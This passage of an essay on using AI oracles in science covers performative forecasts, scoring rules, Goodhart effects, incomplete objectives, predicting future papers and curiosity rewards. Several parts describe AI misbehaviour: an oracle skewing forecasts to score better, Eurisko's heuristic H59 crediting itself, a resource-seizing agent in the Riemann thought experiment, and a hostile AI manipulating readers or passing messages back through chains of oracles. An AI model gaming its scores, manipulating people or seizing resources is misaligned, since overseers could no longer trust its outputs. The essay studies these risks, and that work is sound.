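The council presumably wants a forecast to help it decide whether to fund the programme, so it could ask how likely a drug is if it funds the programme and how likely if it doesn't. Each answer then takes the decision as given, which removes much of the forecast's influence on the outcome, but the oracle can now influence the decision.

Hudson discusses an example that fits our chemist. Compound A has a 50 percent chance of working and compound B has a 25 percent chance, and she tests whichever gets the higher forecast. The oracle's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result, and it is scored only on the compound she tests. If the oracle reports the true probabilities, she tests A, and its expected score is −0.69. If it gives A only a 20 percent chance but reports B's true probability, she tests B, and its expected score is −0.56.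 The oracle therefore scores higher on average by understating A's chance of working, because B's result is easier to predict.

Hudson's solution uses two predictors and gives each one its own score minus the other's. A predictor gains nothing by steering the chemist towards an easier prediction, because that raises both scores equally. Lying is risky because the other predictor can exploit it. If one predictor gives 20 percent for compound A, the other can honestly give 50 percent. The chemist follows the more favourable forecast and tests A, and the honest predictor comes out ahead by an average of 0.22.

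Hudson proves that under this arrangement the chemist picks the best option whenever neither predictor could do better by changing its own forecasts. Among scoring rules that treat all options and outcomes alike, only this kind of direct competition guarantees that result, so developers are unlikely to get the guarantee by accident. The proof assumes both predictors know the true probabilities. It also guarantees honest forecasts only for the option she chooses, which is a drawback if she wants to learn about the others.

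In a toy experiment with eight possible actions, a predictor trained in the ordinary way became more accurate about the actions the simulated user chose but less accurate about the actions overall, and the user's results soon stopped improving. With competitive training, both the forecasts and the user's results kept improving. But Hudson deliberately trained the system on how its forecasts affected the user's choice, so the experiment can't show how often real systems would learn this behavior.

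The options also have to be specific. "Fund the programme" leaves open how much money the programme gets and how hard people work on it, and a forecast can still affect both. Hudson's method lets the user narrow down a very long list of detailed options with relatively few comparisons, but someone has to describe the options first.

### Forecasts that stay true once published

Another approach is to look for a forecast that accounts for people's reactions to it. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest adjusting the forecast to the latest outcome, publishing the new forecast, and repeating. For the company that would earn 6 on its own, the forecasts are 6, 7.8, 8.88 and so on, approaching 10.5. Each step treats the outcome as fixed, so the procedure never rewards the system for making events easier to predict.

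This works well for the company because it has only one self-consistent forecast. If there were several, the starting point would determine which one the procedure reaches. Perdomo proves that systems can efficiently learn forecasts that match outcomes even while influencing them, but he also shows that such forecasts can be useless. Suppose a funder announces a 50 percent chance of success for each of 100 projects and splits its money equally among them, and half succeed. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use them to choose which projects to back.

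Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, thinks it is a mistake to have the oracle choose a single number. He also rejects the counterfactual oracle, which answers as if nobody will read its answer, because that answer "describes the wrong world" for anyone who does read it. In his example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will see the reply. Announcing 0.1 would make 0.1 correct, and the same is true of 0.8 and 0.9. Her question gives the oracle no grounds for choosing among these numbers, yet its choice decides her company's future. A capable system might learn to use that freedom for its own ends.

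Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, determined by a rule that people set in advance. The set starts with the probability of the outcome if the oracle declined to answer. The oracle then adds the probabilities that would result if people acted on any part of the set so far, and continues until there are no new ones to add. Readers can act on whichever part of the final set they prefer, and the resulting probability will still be in the full set.

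If higher forecasts never lead to worse outcomes, and people react to a range no more extremely than to the numbers in it, the smallest interval that satisfies the rule runs from the outcome without an answer to the self-consistent forecast that repeated updating would reach from there. For the company above, this would be 6 to 10.5. If the founder's chance without a forecast is 0.4, repeated updating lowers it to 0.1, so the oracle reports 0.1 to 0.4. When people's reactions don't affect the outcome, the interval shrinks to a single number.

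The founder might reasonably object that the interval leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, either of which would also come true if announced. If her chance without a forecast had been 0.85, the same rule would have given 0.85 to 0.9. Heitzig offers a variant that covers every self-consistent forecast, but its answer of 0.1 to 0.9 is too wide to be of much use to her investors. People still have to choose between the two rules. The system also has to estimate how people would react to answers that nobody has ever announced, and Heitzig leaves that estimation as an open problem. So far the proposal consists of proofs and a small numerical example.

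His objection to counterfactual answers seems right for the council's funding forecast but weaker for warnings, where people ask because they hope to make the prediction false. When several forecasts are self-consistent, Bengio and colleagues would have the code in Scientist AI's scaffold select one by explicit rules that people can audit. Heitzig suggests his set as one such rule, though the scaffold would then have to release a set instead of one number.

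### Questions with fixed answers

Much of science avoids this problem because an oracle's answer doesn't change the mass of the electron, the shape of a protein or the truth of a conjecture. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, performative predictions occur wherever a model makes predictions about people.

A small change in wording can turn a question about a fixed fact into one whose answer affects the outcome. Whether a conjecture is true is fixed, but whether anyone will prove it by 2030 depends partly on how many mathematicians the forecast encourages to try. A compound's approval as a drug, unlike its binding to a protein, depends on investors, doctors and regulators, who may respond to a prediction. Asking an oracle to predict a paper that scientists will write is also performative, because the scientists might read the prediction first.

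The incentive disappears only if the answer also can't influence how the reward is decided. Everitt and colleagues give theorem proving as an example that meets this condition, because a program can check the proof. If a committee grades the oracle's account of what a protein does, a persuasive account can earn a better grade without being any truer. Even a measurement can be influenced, because physicists who know the predicted value may look harder for mistakes when their result disagrees with it. They can avoid this by keeping the prediction sealed until they have finished the analysis.

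## Turning a scientific aim into a question

A forecast can't change how a protein folds, but anyone asking about proteins still has to put the question into words. Our chemist, who wants to cure pulmonary fibrosis, can turn that aim into several quite different questions, depending on how much she lets the oracle choose.

### One aim, four questions

The narrowest kind of question is whether a statement is true, such as whether a particular compound reduces scar tissue in mice. The chemist has picked the compound herself, and the oracle only returns a probability. Her question doesn't specify the dose, the length of the treatment or what else happens to the mice, so a "yes" could be correct even if the dose is so toxic that the animals stop growing new tissue of any kind, including scars. That would be bad luck, since nobody searched for a compound with this flaw.

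A scientist can ask for an object with a given property, such as a compound that reduces scar tissue in mice. The system then searches perhaps millions of compounds for the one that scores best on the stated test. That compound could be a poison that stops all wounds from healing, or one that leaves the scars alone but keeps the laboratory's dye from sticking to them, so that the slides look clean. She can rule out each of these once she has seen it.

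In *The NP genie*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson lists questions of this kind, whose answers people could check once they had them. For example, he would ask where the remains of Malaysia Flight 370 are, or ask for a sketch of a proof that experts could probably complete. It is harder to ask for a cure for people this way, because checking it takes a clinical trial. The words "in mice" make the chemist's question quick to check, but also incomplete.

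She can also ask for a plan that ends pulmonary fibrosis by 2040. This request doesn't list everything the plan must not damage, and no such list could be complete. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI could bring deadly diseases down to zero by eliminating all life. Less drastic plans would also satisfy the request as worded. The disease mostly affects older people, so a plan could reduce cases by letting fewer people grow old. Health ministries could also narrow the diagnosis until no patient qualified. A reader would reject these plans immediately, but might well miss one harmful step among 200 sensible ones.

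Finally, she can ask the oracle to tell her something important about the disease. This question includes no test of success, so even a recipe for an aerosol that scars healthy lungs would count as an important answer. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), a post about his competition for good oracle questions, asked which question would have the most earthshattering answer. The commenter suggested asking how to make a swarm of nuclear asbestos nanobots from household items, with an answer persuasive enough that someone would publish it.

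A capable system could probably infer what the chemist means. Armstrong and O'Rourke rely on this for their low-bandwidth oracle, which could work out what its users want from the permitted answers and from how they give out rewards. They think it could therefore serve goals that people recognise only when they see them. But a system that has inferred the chemist's intention will still return the answer that scores best, so the score has to reflect that intention. If she scores answers by her own later judgement, the system will look for whatever she will judge favourably.

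### The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. In one thought experiment, someone asks a very capable AI to settle it. More computers would improve the AI's chances, so it takes over the Earth's resources to build them, and humanity dies as a side effect. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* attributes the idea to Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, but the Alignment Forum entry *riemann hypothesis catastrophe* says only that it may have started with him.

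The request sets no limit on what the system may use while it works, though the question itself is fine and the proof could be correct. An AI told to make as many paperclips as possible would have the same reason to seize the Earth. An AI-assisted proof settled the hypothesis in November 2026 without any such disaster, but the story is about a far more powerful agent with no limit on its resources.

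The plan to end pulmonary fibrosis is dangerous in a different way, because the harm begins only when a health ministry carries it out. It therefore helps to separate harm done while computing an answer from harm done by following it.

An oracle can avoid the harm done while computing, but only if its developers fix its computing budget in advance, as Bostrom did by specifying five seconds and certain circuits, and give it no way to obtain more. It also helps if the system has no reason to seek more. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a model trained purely to predict makes each prediction as good as it can and never chooses one to make later ones easier. Such a model would have no reason to turn the world into a supercomputer, unless it was predicting an agent that would do so. The danger returns if the oracle is secretly an agent with its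 own goals, or if the surrounding code rents more machines whenever the oracle requests them.

Even a perfectly confined oracle can cause harm, because people may act on its answers. The only safeguard it adds against this harm is that somebody can decide not to act, so the wording of the question matters most when the asker intends to do what the answer recommends.

### Why the best-scoring answer disappoints

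Suppose the chemist has 1,000 compounds and a program that scores each one. The compounds' true values follow a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1. Each score is the true value plus an error, and the errors follow a separate bell curve with the same average and variance. She takes the compound with the highest score.

The variances add up, so the scores have variance 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which gives

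average winning score = 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6

True value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of any high score is error, and the top-scoring compound's true value is only about 2.3. The best compound on the list has a true value of 3.2 on average, but she usually does not pick it.

Choosing the highest score selects for large errors as well as good compounds. With a million compounds, the winning score would average 6.9 and the true value 3.4. The larger search still finds a better compound on average in this example, but the gap between the score and the true value grows from 2.3 to 3.4.

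This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Bengio and colleagues retell the story, probably invented, of a factory that had to produce a certain number of nails and made huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. When the quota changed to weight, the factory made enormous nails that were just as useless. The selection procedure has only the measure to go on. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes the same point about AI models, which can't distinguish a proxy from the task it stands for.

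The outcome depends heavily on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the program scores 99 percent of compounds exactly right but scores the rest 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. This could happen if a simulation broke down on unusual molecules. The errors still have variance 1. Among 1,000 compounds, about five have a score 10 too high, and one of them almost always gets the top score. That score averages about 11, but the compound's true value averages only 1.1. The chemist would do better with a list of 100 compounds, where the top scorer's true value averages 1.6, because most lists of that length don't contain a badly overrated compound.

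In this example no error is larger than 10. Heavy-tailed errors have no upper limit, and extreme ones are much more common than under a bell curve. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values aren't, longer searches keep finding larger errors, and the winner's true value eventually falls back towards 0, the average for a compound picked at random.

A predictor like the one LawZero wants to build should avoid some of this, because it would report the expected true value instead of the raw score. In the bell-curve case, it would halve every score, so the chemist would know what to expect, but the same compound would still rank first. In the other case, it would treat a score of 11 as almost certainly including an error of 10, and would choose a compound with a true value of about 3.2. To do this, the predictor needs information about the kinds of errors the scoring program makes. It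 also doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing.

### Objectives that leave something out

A score can be accurate about everything it covers and still leave out things people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove how bad the consequences can be. They describe the world by a list of attributes, each with a lowest possible level. A person wants more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point she can have more of one only by giving up some of another. She gives an AI system an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the system keeps improving the world according to that objective for as long as it can.

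In their example, a company runs a system that recommends content. The company cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Its overall utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement.

Say revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being start at 7, for a utility of 16. The system raises revenue and engagement together, taking the resources equally from diversity and well-being. Utility rises at first, reaching 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the objective can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. Utility is then about 14, lower than at the start, although the objective rose throughout.

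The general theorem's main assumption is, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when extra amounts of an attribute become less and less valuable compared with what must be given up to get them. Under this assumption, a system optimizing any fixed objective that leaves something out will eventually push utility below any given level, however low, if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is true however the system searches, as long as the objective rewards more of each attribute it does mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without the assumption some incomplete objectives don't have this result.

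The proof assumes that the person sets a minimum acceptable level of utility. From the acceptable state that scores highest on the objective, the system can still raise the score by slightly lowering an attribute the objective omits and using the freed resources to increase one it includes. So whatever the minimum, some state below it scores higher on the objective than every acceptable state.

The theorem is about a system that acts on the world directly, but an oracle that only writes plans leads to much the same result if it searches for the highest-scoring plan and people carry that plan out faithfully. If the chemist's question mentions only scarring and survival, the highest-scoring plan could damage patients' livers, cause them discomfort or use up the rest of the health budget for a slightly better result.

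The theorem is also only a partial guide to practice. It describes what happens when an objective is optimized as far as possible, and picking from 1,000 compounds falls far short of that. It doesn't give the point at which results start getting worse, and in the example they improved first. Many useful drugs came from optimizing incomplete objectives only moderately.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to the set-up can help. One is to make the system keep every omitted attribute unchanged. An objective that values the remaining attributes correctly then produces only real gains. But this requires the system to preserve a long list of attributes that nobody has written down.

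The other change is to let the person update the objective regularly. This alone isn't enough, because a system might destroy a great deal of an attribute the objective omits for a tiny gain, and the safest policy would then be to switch it off immediately. If the system never wastes resources, the person can name the attributes that matter most to her now, let it make a small improvement, and then choose again. The chemist does something similar when a compound damages livers and she adds the liver to her next question. Updating the objective works badly for damage that takes ten years to appear.

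### Asking for a paper from the future

The chemist could try to avoid specifying a cure. Language models learn to predict text, so she could give one the title page of a paper from a good medical journal, dated 2040, and let it write the rest. By then, researchers would have had years to work out what counts as a cure. Hubinger and colleagues examine this approach in detail, using AI safety research as their main example.

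The wording of a prompt affects the answer. When GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, was given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When it was also told that the document was a technical report from ARC, a research group in the field, it wrote a report claiming to present a full solution. This looked more like the desired answer, but the model had only predicted a document that claims to solve the problem. Users of such a model can specify what a document looks like, but not that its contents are true.

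A future date in the prompt can also cause trouble, because a model that has never seen text from 2040 may predict what somebody today would write if they were pretending it was 2040. When Hubinger and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether newspaper articles were authentic, it often rated those dated after 2022 as doubtful, even when it had rated the same article as authentic with an earlier date. They suggest training models on text in the order people wrote it, or labelling all training text with its true date and source.

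They worry most that the predicted author may be an AI. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was probably the work of humans, but by 2022 it was almost certainly the work of a computer. Similarly, the better the paper someone asks for, the more likely the model is to predict that an AI wrote it. If the predicted author is a hostile AI, the model will write what it predicts that AI would want people to read.

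Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a hostile, highly capable AI already existing, and 1 in 100,000 to human researchers publishing a cure within the month. If such an AI would certainly publish a paper reporting a cure, the model's estimates imply odds of about 100 to 1 that an AI wrote the paper. This holds even if no such AI exists, as long as the model rates one as more likely than the human breakthrough.

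Hubinger and colleagues deliberately assume the worst when they treat reading any such text as fatal. A mediocre model imitating a brilliant schemer might just write a bad paper, and it's unclear why a hostile AI would choose to write about lung disease. But the milder problem is real. Because AI systems now produce research themselves, a request for an outstanding paper no longer guarantees a prediction of what careful human scientists would conclude.

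Hubinger and colleagues consider several ways around this. Developers could remove all AI-written text from the training data, but a hostile AI could get people to write for it. Developers could also ask about a world in which a disaster has destroyed the computer chip factories, but a strange premise can make strange explanations more likely. The researchers conclude that this approach can't safely provide anything beyond what some conceivable human society could have produced.

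Bengio and colleagues raise a related mathematical problem. The probability of an answer given a premise is a ratio whose denominator is the probability of the premise. If the premise is impossible, the ratio is zero divided by zero, and training can't single out any answer as correct. They would have the guardrail reject questions with impossible premises, and also those with very improbable ones, especially if the answer could do harm. That might rule out a request for a cure published yesterday.

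### The oracle question contest

In *Contest* (2019), Armstrong offered $1,000 for questions that were both safe and useful. Entrants had to write for either of his two designs, the counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only for answers nobody reads, or the low-bandwidth oracle, which picks its answers from a list.

Wei Dai won the prize for counterfactual oracles. In one of his entries, he proposed asking the oracle for the best posts that would appear on an AI safety forum during a future period if nobody saw its answer. Another entry, "Plagiarize the future", extended this to newspapers, journals and other publications. The chemist could ask for next year's most-cited papers on pulmonary fibrosis. When the answer stays hidden, a program waits for the real papers and rewards the oracle based on how similar its answer is to them.

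She gets at most a year's head start this way, and only on work that people would have done anyway. Citation count is also an imperfect score, though less dangerous here than usual, because the oracle only copies what scientists produce rather than searching all possible papers for the one that would attract the most citations. The program that judges similarity must be hard to fool, and Wei Dai suggested a simpler one to use if necessary.

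Someone asked what would happen if another AI had written some of the future posts to manipulate their readers. Hubinger and colleagues later analysed this danger. Wei Dai suggested predicting a private forum within a safety team instead. Another entrant, cousin_it, won $150 for finding that the danger can spread from one oracle to another. Suppose an oracle predicts what its users would write a week from now, and during that week they consult another oracle that looks a further week ahead. Through a chain of such oracles, a hostile AI that appears a year from now could pass a message back to the present, one week at a time. As a precaution, users could stop consulting oracles for a week whenever a one-week oracle's answer is hidden.

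Two entries shared the prize for low-bandwidth oracles. Wei Dai proposed asking where investigators would find evidence of the most serious crime in progress. William_S proposed asking for criticism of a plan, which the chemist could easily do with her drug trial. She lists twenty ways the trial might fail, and the oracle picks one. She then spends a week thinking about that one and another drawn at random, and rewards the oracle if its choice was more useful. She doesn't have to define a good trial, but the oracle can only pick failures she has already thought of.

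One proposal was to ask the oracle which question is the most important to ask. This doesn't work with a low-bandwidth oracle, because someone would first have to list the possible answers.

### Choosing less hard and asking for less

The chemist can weaken the selection by picking at random from the 100 highest-scoring of her 1,000 compounds instead of taking the top one. If the errors follow a bell curve, this lowers the average true value of her pick from 2.3 to 1.2. But if the program badly misjudges one compound in a hundred, the average rises from 1.1 to 1.7, and her chance of picking a badly overrated compound drops from almost certain to about 5 percent.

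By the same arithmetic, drawing from the top tenth of a list makes any kind of bad answer at most ten times as likely as drawing from the whole list. This is reassuring if the list contains plans that doctors have proposed, since few of those are catastrophic. But if it contains every plan anyone could write down, ten times the original risk may be far too much. Bengio and colleagues also warn that drawing plans that are likely to succeed can come close to picking the best plan, with the same dangers.

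The chemist could instead ask for an explanation of why lungs scar. The system then doesn't have to search for a way to bring about a result in the world, so it has less opportunity to find a harmful shortcut. Bengio and colleagues want users to be able to question each part of an explanation and get more detail, much as scientists question one another's claims. This questioning won't uncover knowledge that the system can't put into words, and the chemist still has to work out a treatment from the explanation.

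Splitting the problem into parts makes each request less ambitious. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a paper solving one small part is more likely to have a human author than a paper solving the whole problem. But the parts have to be independent. If the chemist feeds one predicted paper into the next request, she is describing a world where a year of research appeared overnight, which again suggests an AI author. The risk also adds up over many separate requests. If one predicted paper in 1,000 would come from a hostile AI, she should expect to get one after about 1,000 requests, unless the risks are closely linked.

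An entrant in Armstrong's contest, evhub, proposed a version in which a person answers the main question with the oracle's help on smaller ones, and the oracle is rewarded for matching the person's answer. Another reader found a loophole in which the oracle could answer every question with a convincing argument for repeating that argument. Anyone it convinced would give the argument as their own answer, so the two answers would match perfectly.

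The chemist can also allow for several interpretations of her question. By "cure" she might mean that scars disappear, that patients breathe more easily or that they live longer. Bengio and colleagues propose something similar for safety rules. Their system would consider every plausible interpretation of a rule and block an action that is too likely to violate the rule under any one of them. This is stricter than averaging the risk across interpretations. Suppose a plan is harmless under an interpretation that is 95 percent likely to be correct, but certain to cause harm under another that is 5 percent likely. The average risk is 5 percent, which might be acceptable, but the stricter approach blocks the plan as long as the less likely interpretation still counts as plausible.

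If the rule counts too many readings as plausible, it will block almost everything. It also can't help when every reading leaves out the same thing, as all three of the chemist's readings leave out the liver. Bengio and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a complete list of what is unacceptable, and would accept a small, known risk of failure instead. Aviation does this, with a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but Bengio and colleagues think AI researchers are still far from measuring their risks that precisely.

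## Letting the system propose what to investigate

So far the chemist has always arrived with a question. She might prefer the system to tell her which questions are worth asking, but when she asked for "something important", she gave no way to measure success. AI researchers have tried for decades to develop such a measure, mostly to give learning programs something to do when nobody had set them a task. Those programs were usually agents, but an oracle that ranks possible investigations needs the same kind of measure.

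### Novelty and surprise

The simplest score is novelty. The program records what it has encountered and favours whatever it has encountered least often, or whatever differs most from its nearest earlier find. For the chemist, this difference might be the distance between a new compound and the most similar one in the literature. Someone has to define that distance. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, point out that when there are more possible objects than anyone could ever encounter, a novelty score depends completely on how the program groups similar objects together. If it treats every distinct structure as new, for example, it can keep finding new compounds by adding one carbon atom at a time to the same tail.

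Another score is prediction error. The program predicts what will happen next, and the reward is

−log₂ P(what happened)

An event the program thought 90 percent likely earns 0.15 bits of reward, and one it thought 1 percent likely earns 6.6. This reward works surprisingly well in video games. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments using only a version of it. In about three quarters of the Atari games, the better of the two main versions of the agent scored more points than random play, although points were not part of its reward. When both players in a game of Pong were trained this way, their rallies eventually grew so long that they broke the emulator. Burda and colleagues suspect that the reward works well in games because designers put new things along the path to winning. In research on lung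 disease, new observations are not arranged to lead toward a useful answer.

The best-known failure is the "noisy TV". A screen that shows random pictures is always unpredictable, so a learner rewarded for prediction error has a reason to keep watching it. Burda and colleagues put one in a maze of nine rooms and gave the agent a button to change the channel. Curious agents typically learned to reach the goal every time without the TV. Adding it made them learn far more slowly, though some runs eventually succeeded. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a smaller version where watching TV moves the learner at random between two states, so its predictions there are right half the time, however long it watches. With a strong enough curiosity reward, the learner reliably settled on watching TV and never collected the real reward.

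The noisy-TV problem also arises in laboratories, where a cell line may behave differently every week. An oracle that prioritized the experiments it predicted worst would recommend the chemist's least reliable test.

One attempted fix was to reward the agent only for surprises about things it can affect. As *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts, this fails if the agent can change the TV channel with a remote control. A better fix is to reward the fall in prediction error over time. Errors in predicting static never fall, so static earns no reward. But the agent can still earn rewards by learning dull things. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, imagine an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly new patterns.

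### Compression progress

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has the most ambitious proposal. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008), a system stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter descriptions of it. Its reward is the number of bits it saves:

interest = length of the old description − length of the new one

The system gets a large reward for finding the law of gravity, because the law takes only a few symbols to write down and shortens the record of every falling apple. It gets no reward for watching a dark room, whose description is already as short as it can be, or a screen of white noise, whose description never gets shorter. Schmidhuber calls an unusually large reduction in description length a discovery, which seems about right for physics.

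Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls his objection in *AI Alignment*, a talk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. He told Schmidhuber that the way to maximize this reward is to build a device that encrypts a stream of ones and zeros and later reveals the key. A million encrypted ones look random and take about a million bits to store, but with the key, a short program can reproduce them. The system saves nearly a million bits without learning anything about the world, and it can repeat the process.

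The trick requires a system that can produce its own data. An oracle could at most recommend building the device, and the chemist would presumably refuse to build it.

She would still have a practical problem, because she could measure compression progress only after doing the work. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ask whether past progress predicts future progress. In an abstract model of data as strings of bits, they prove that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. They found the same pattern in experiments on three simple kinds of computer program. Closing a research field on this basis would be rash, because the theorem covers a system compressing a fixed string, while science keeps collecting new data. Douglas Lenat, who wrote one of the first discovery programs, thought a researcher who drops every topic as soon as progress levels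 off would only ever make superficial discoveries.

### Eurisko takes the credit

*EURISKO* (1983) describes Lenat's program of the same name, which stored concepts and rules of thumb, or heuristics, and gave each a number called its Worth. The program looked for new concepts in eight fields, from number theory to chip design, and could also write new heuristics. One field was Traveller, a game of fleet design. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* reports that energy guns started with a Worth of 500, which fell to 100 after simulated battles showed that cheap armour stopped them. The fleets Eurisko helped design won the game's competition two years running, according to LessWrong's entry on the program.

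One of the first heuristics Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached almost the maximum Worth. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, Lenat recalls that his team was excited but couldn't see what made the rule so good. They eventually found that whenever the program made a conjecture of high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. In LessWrong's slightly different version, a heuristic listed itself as the creator of other useful heuristics.

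Eurisko cheated without being programmed to. It tried many variations on its rules and kept those with high scores, but the rules could edit the record that determined their scores. The obvious remedy is to prevent whatever is being scored from changing the record, which is easier with an oracle than with a program that rewrites itself.

### Asking a language model

We may not need a formula for what is interesting, because language models are trained on a huge amount of what people find interesting. Zhang and colleagues used one to choose tasks for an agent learning to play Crafter, a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. They told GPT-3 which tasks the agent could already do and asked which others were interesting. The training program then picked the tasks GPT-3 had labelled boring a thousand times less often than it otherwise would have.

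The list contained 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 impossible ones. The agent learned 14 of the interesting tasks with the language model's help, 9 when the program used only learning progress to pick tasks, and 3 when it picked them at random. This is a clear improvement, but most of the boring tasks were repeats such as "collect seven wood", which are easy to recognize as dull. In further tests, the model also handled tasks that combined others or merely renamed them.

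Zhang and colleagues expect the judge to fail if a system trains against it, since the system would find tasks the judge overrates. They suggest correcting it regularly with human ratings. Herrmann and Schmidhuber object instead that the model imitates human judgement and may be unable to tell a promising direction from a dead end where people have no intuitions yet. Human judgement is good enough for the chemist, but new ideas about a disease that has resisted treatment for so long may well lie in areas where people lack those intuitions.

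There is some evidence that language models propose a narrow range of research ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) gave models the related work behind real papers and found that their proposals covered a much smaller range than what the human researchers had done. The models repeatedly combined a prominent concept with a neighbouring one. People were more likely to do something specific, such as replacing a part that kept failing or separating two mechanisms that earlier work had confused. A funder who reads 200 of the models' ideas will probably notice the narrowness, but a chemist who asks for one may not, because each idea can look reasonable by itself.

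### What happened when people tried the ideas

A good score for an untested idea doesn't show that the idea is good. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They recruited 43 researchers in natural language processing and randomly assigned each an idea, 24 from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from human experts. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. Expert reviewers then scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from. Other experts had scored the same ideas in an earlier study, before anyone had tried them.

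| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas were rated higher than the human ideas on every measure before the projects were carried out, but lower afterward. With only 43 projects, the final gap could be due to chance, but the larger drop in the AI ideas' ratings almost certainly isn't. Selection of top scorers doesn't explain the drop either, because Si and colleagues didn't choose ideas for their high ratings. The early ratings were a poor guide to the later ones, and the AI ideas first rated more exciting tended to be rated somewhat less exciting than the other AI ideas afterward.

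That study used a model from 2024, but two studies from 2026 used much stronger ones. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed what it wrote.

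Reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas closely resembled those of the human researchers. But they tested those ideas on small, partly artificial datasets, got negative results and took the results seriously. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When other AI systems criticised the drafts, often with good reason, the agents mostly added caveats. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in nearly all the same ways.

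The test covered only two papers. The reviewers had their own favourite approach and knew that an AI had written the papers. Still, Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews so that others can judge, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models.

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, report better results from Station, a simulated research community they built. Six agents running on three models choose their own directions, run experiments and read one another's papers. A supervising agent makes them stick to a proposal for a minimum period, and every 50 rounds they have to stop and consider whether a human researcher would care about their work.

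Du and Chung gave Station the main questions from three prize-quality conference papers, withheld the findings and cut off its internet access. They had divided each paper's findings into about ten parts, and Station recovered 62.7 percent of them on average. OpenAI's Codex, running as a team, recovered 15.4 percent, and another research system, AI Scientist-v2, recovered between 14.4 and 20.6 percent depending on the model. Without the supervisor and the pauses for reflection, Station's score on one of the papers fell from 75.8 to 57.9 percent.

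The models may have seen some of these papers in training. But the rival systems ran on the same models and did much worse, so memory probably doesn't explain the difference. A bigger limitation is that the test rewards agreement with one group of humans. Station also produced an apparently new result in a run with no paper to match. It studied how one language model can pick up a trait, such as a liking for cats, from another model's unrelated strings of digits, and found a way to restore this effect in a case where the effect had failed.

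The two studies don't really conflict, because a report could contain most of a good paper's findings and still get a firm rejection. Both also found that agents drifted towards easy questions. Du and Chung call this the streetlight effect, after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. One of their tasks was to explain how a certain kind of neural network forgets. The agents often tried to improve the network's memory instead, which gave them a score to raise, and they recovered only 41.9 percent of the original paper's findings.

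People chose the main question in every one of these runs. The closest thing to a test of the agents' own choice of topic came when an author of one of the papers rated 24 Station proposals that went beyond that paper. The author gave 75 percent of them a 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they dwelt on minor details. For now, this evidence favours leaving the choice of question to the chemist and asking the system for help with the next step.

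### Choosing experiments by information gain

Once a scientist has a question, she can ask the system which experiment would do most to answer it. Bengio and colleagues think that experiments can be designed without an agent, using the system's predictions. The system samples theories from the posterior and simulates what each one predicts for every candidate experiment. It then scores the experiments by how well their results would distinguish between the theories, and people decide which to run.

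The score is the mutual information between the theory and the result:

I(T; Y | e, D) = H(Y | e, D) − Σ P(T | D) × H(Y | T, e)

Here e is the experiment, Y its result, T a theory and D the data so far, and the sum runs over the theories. H is entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty. For a result that is either yes or no, with probability p of yes, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

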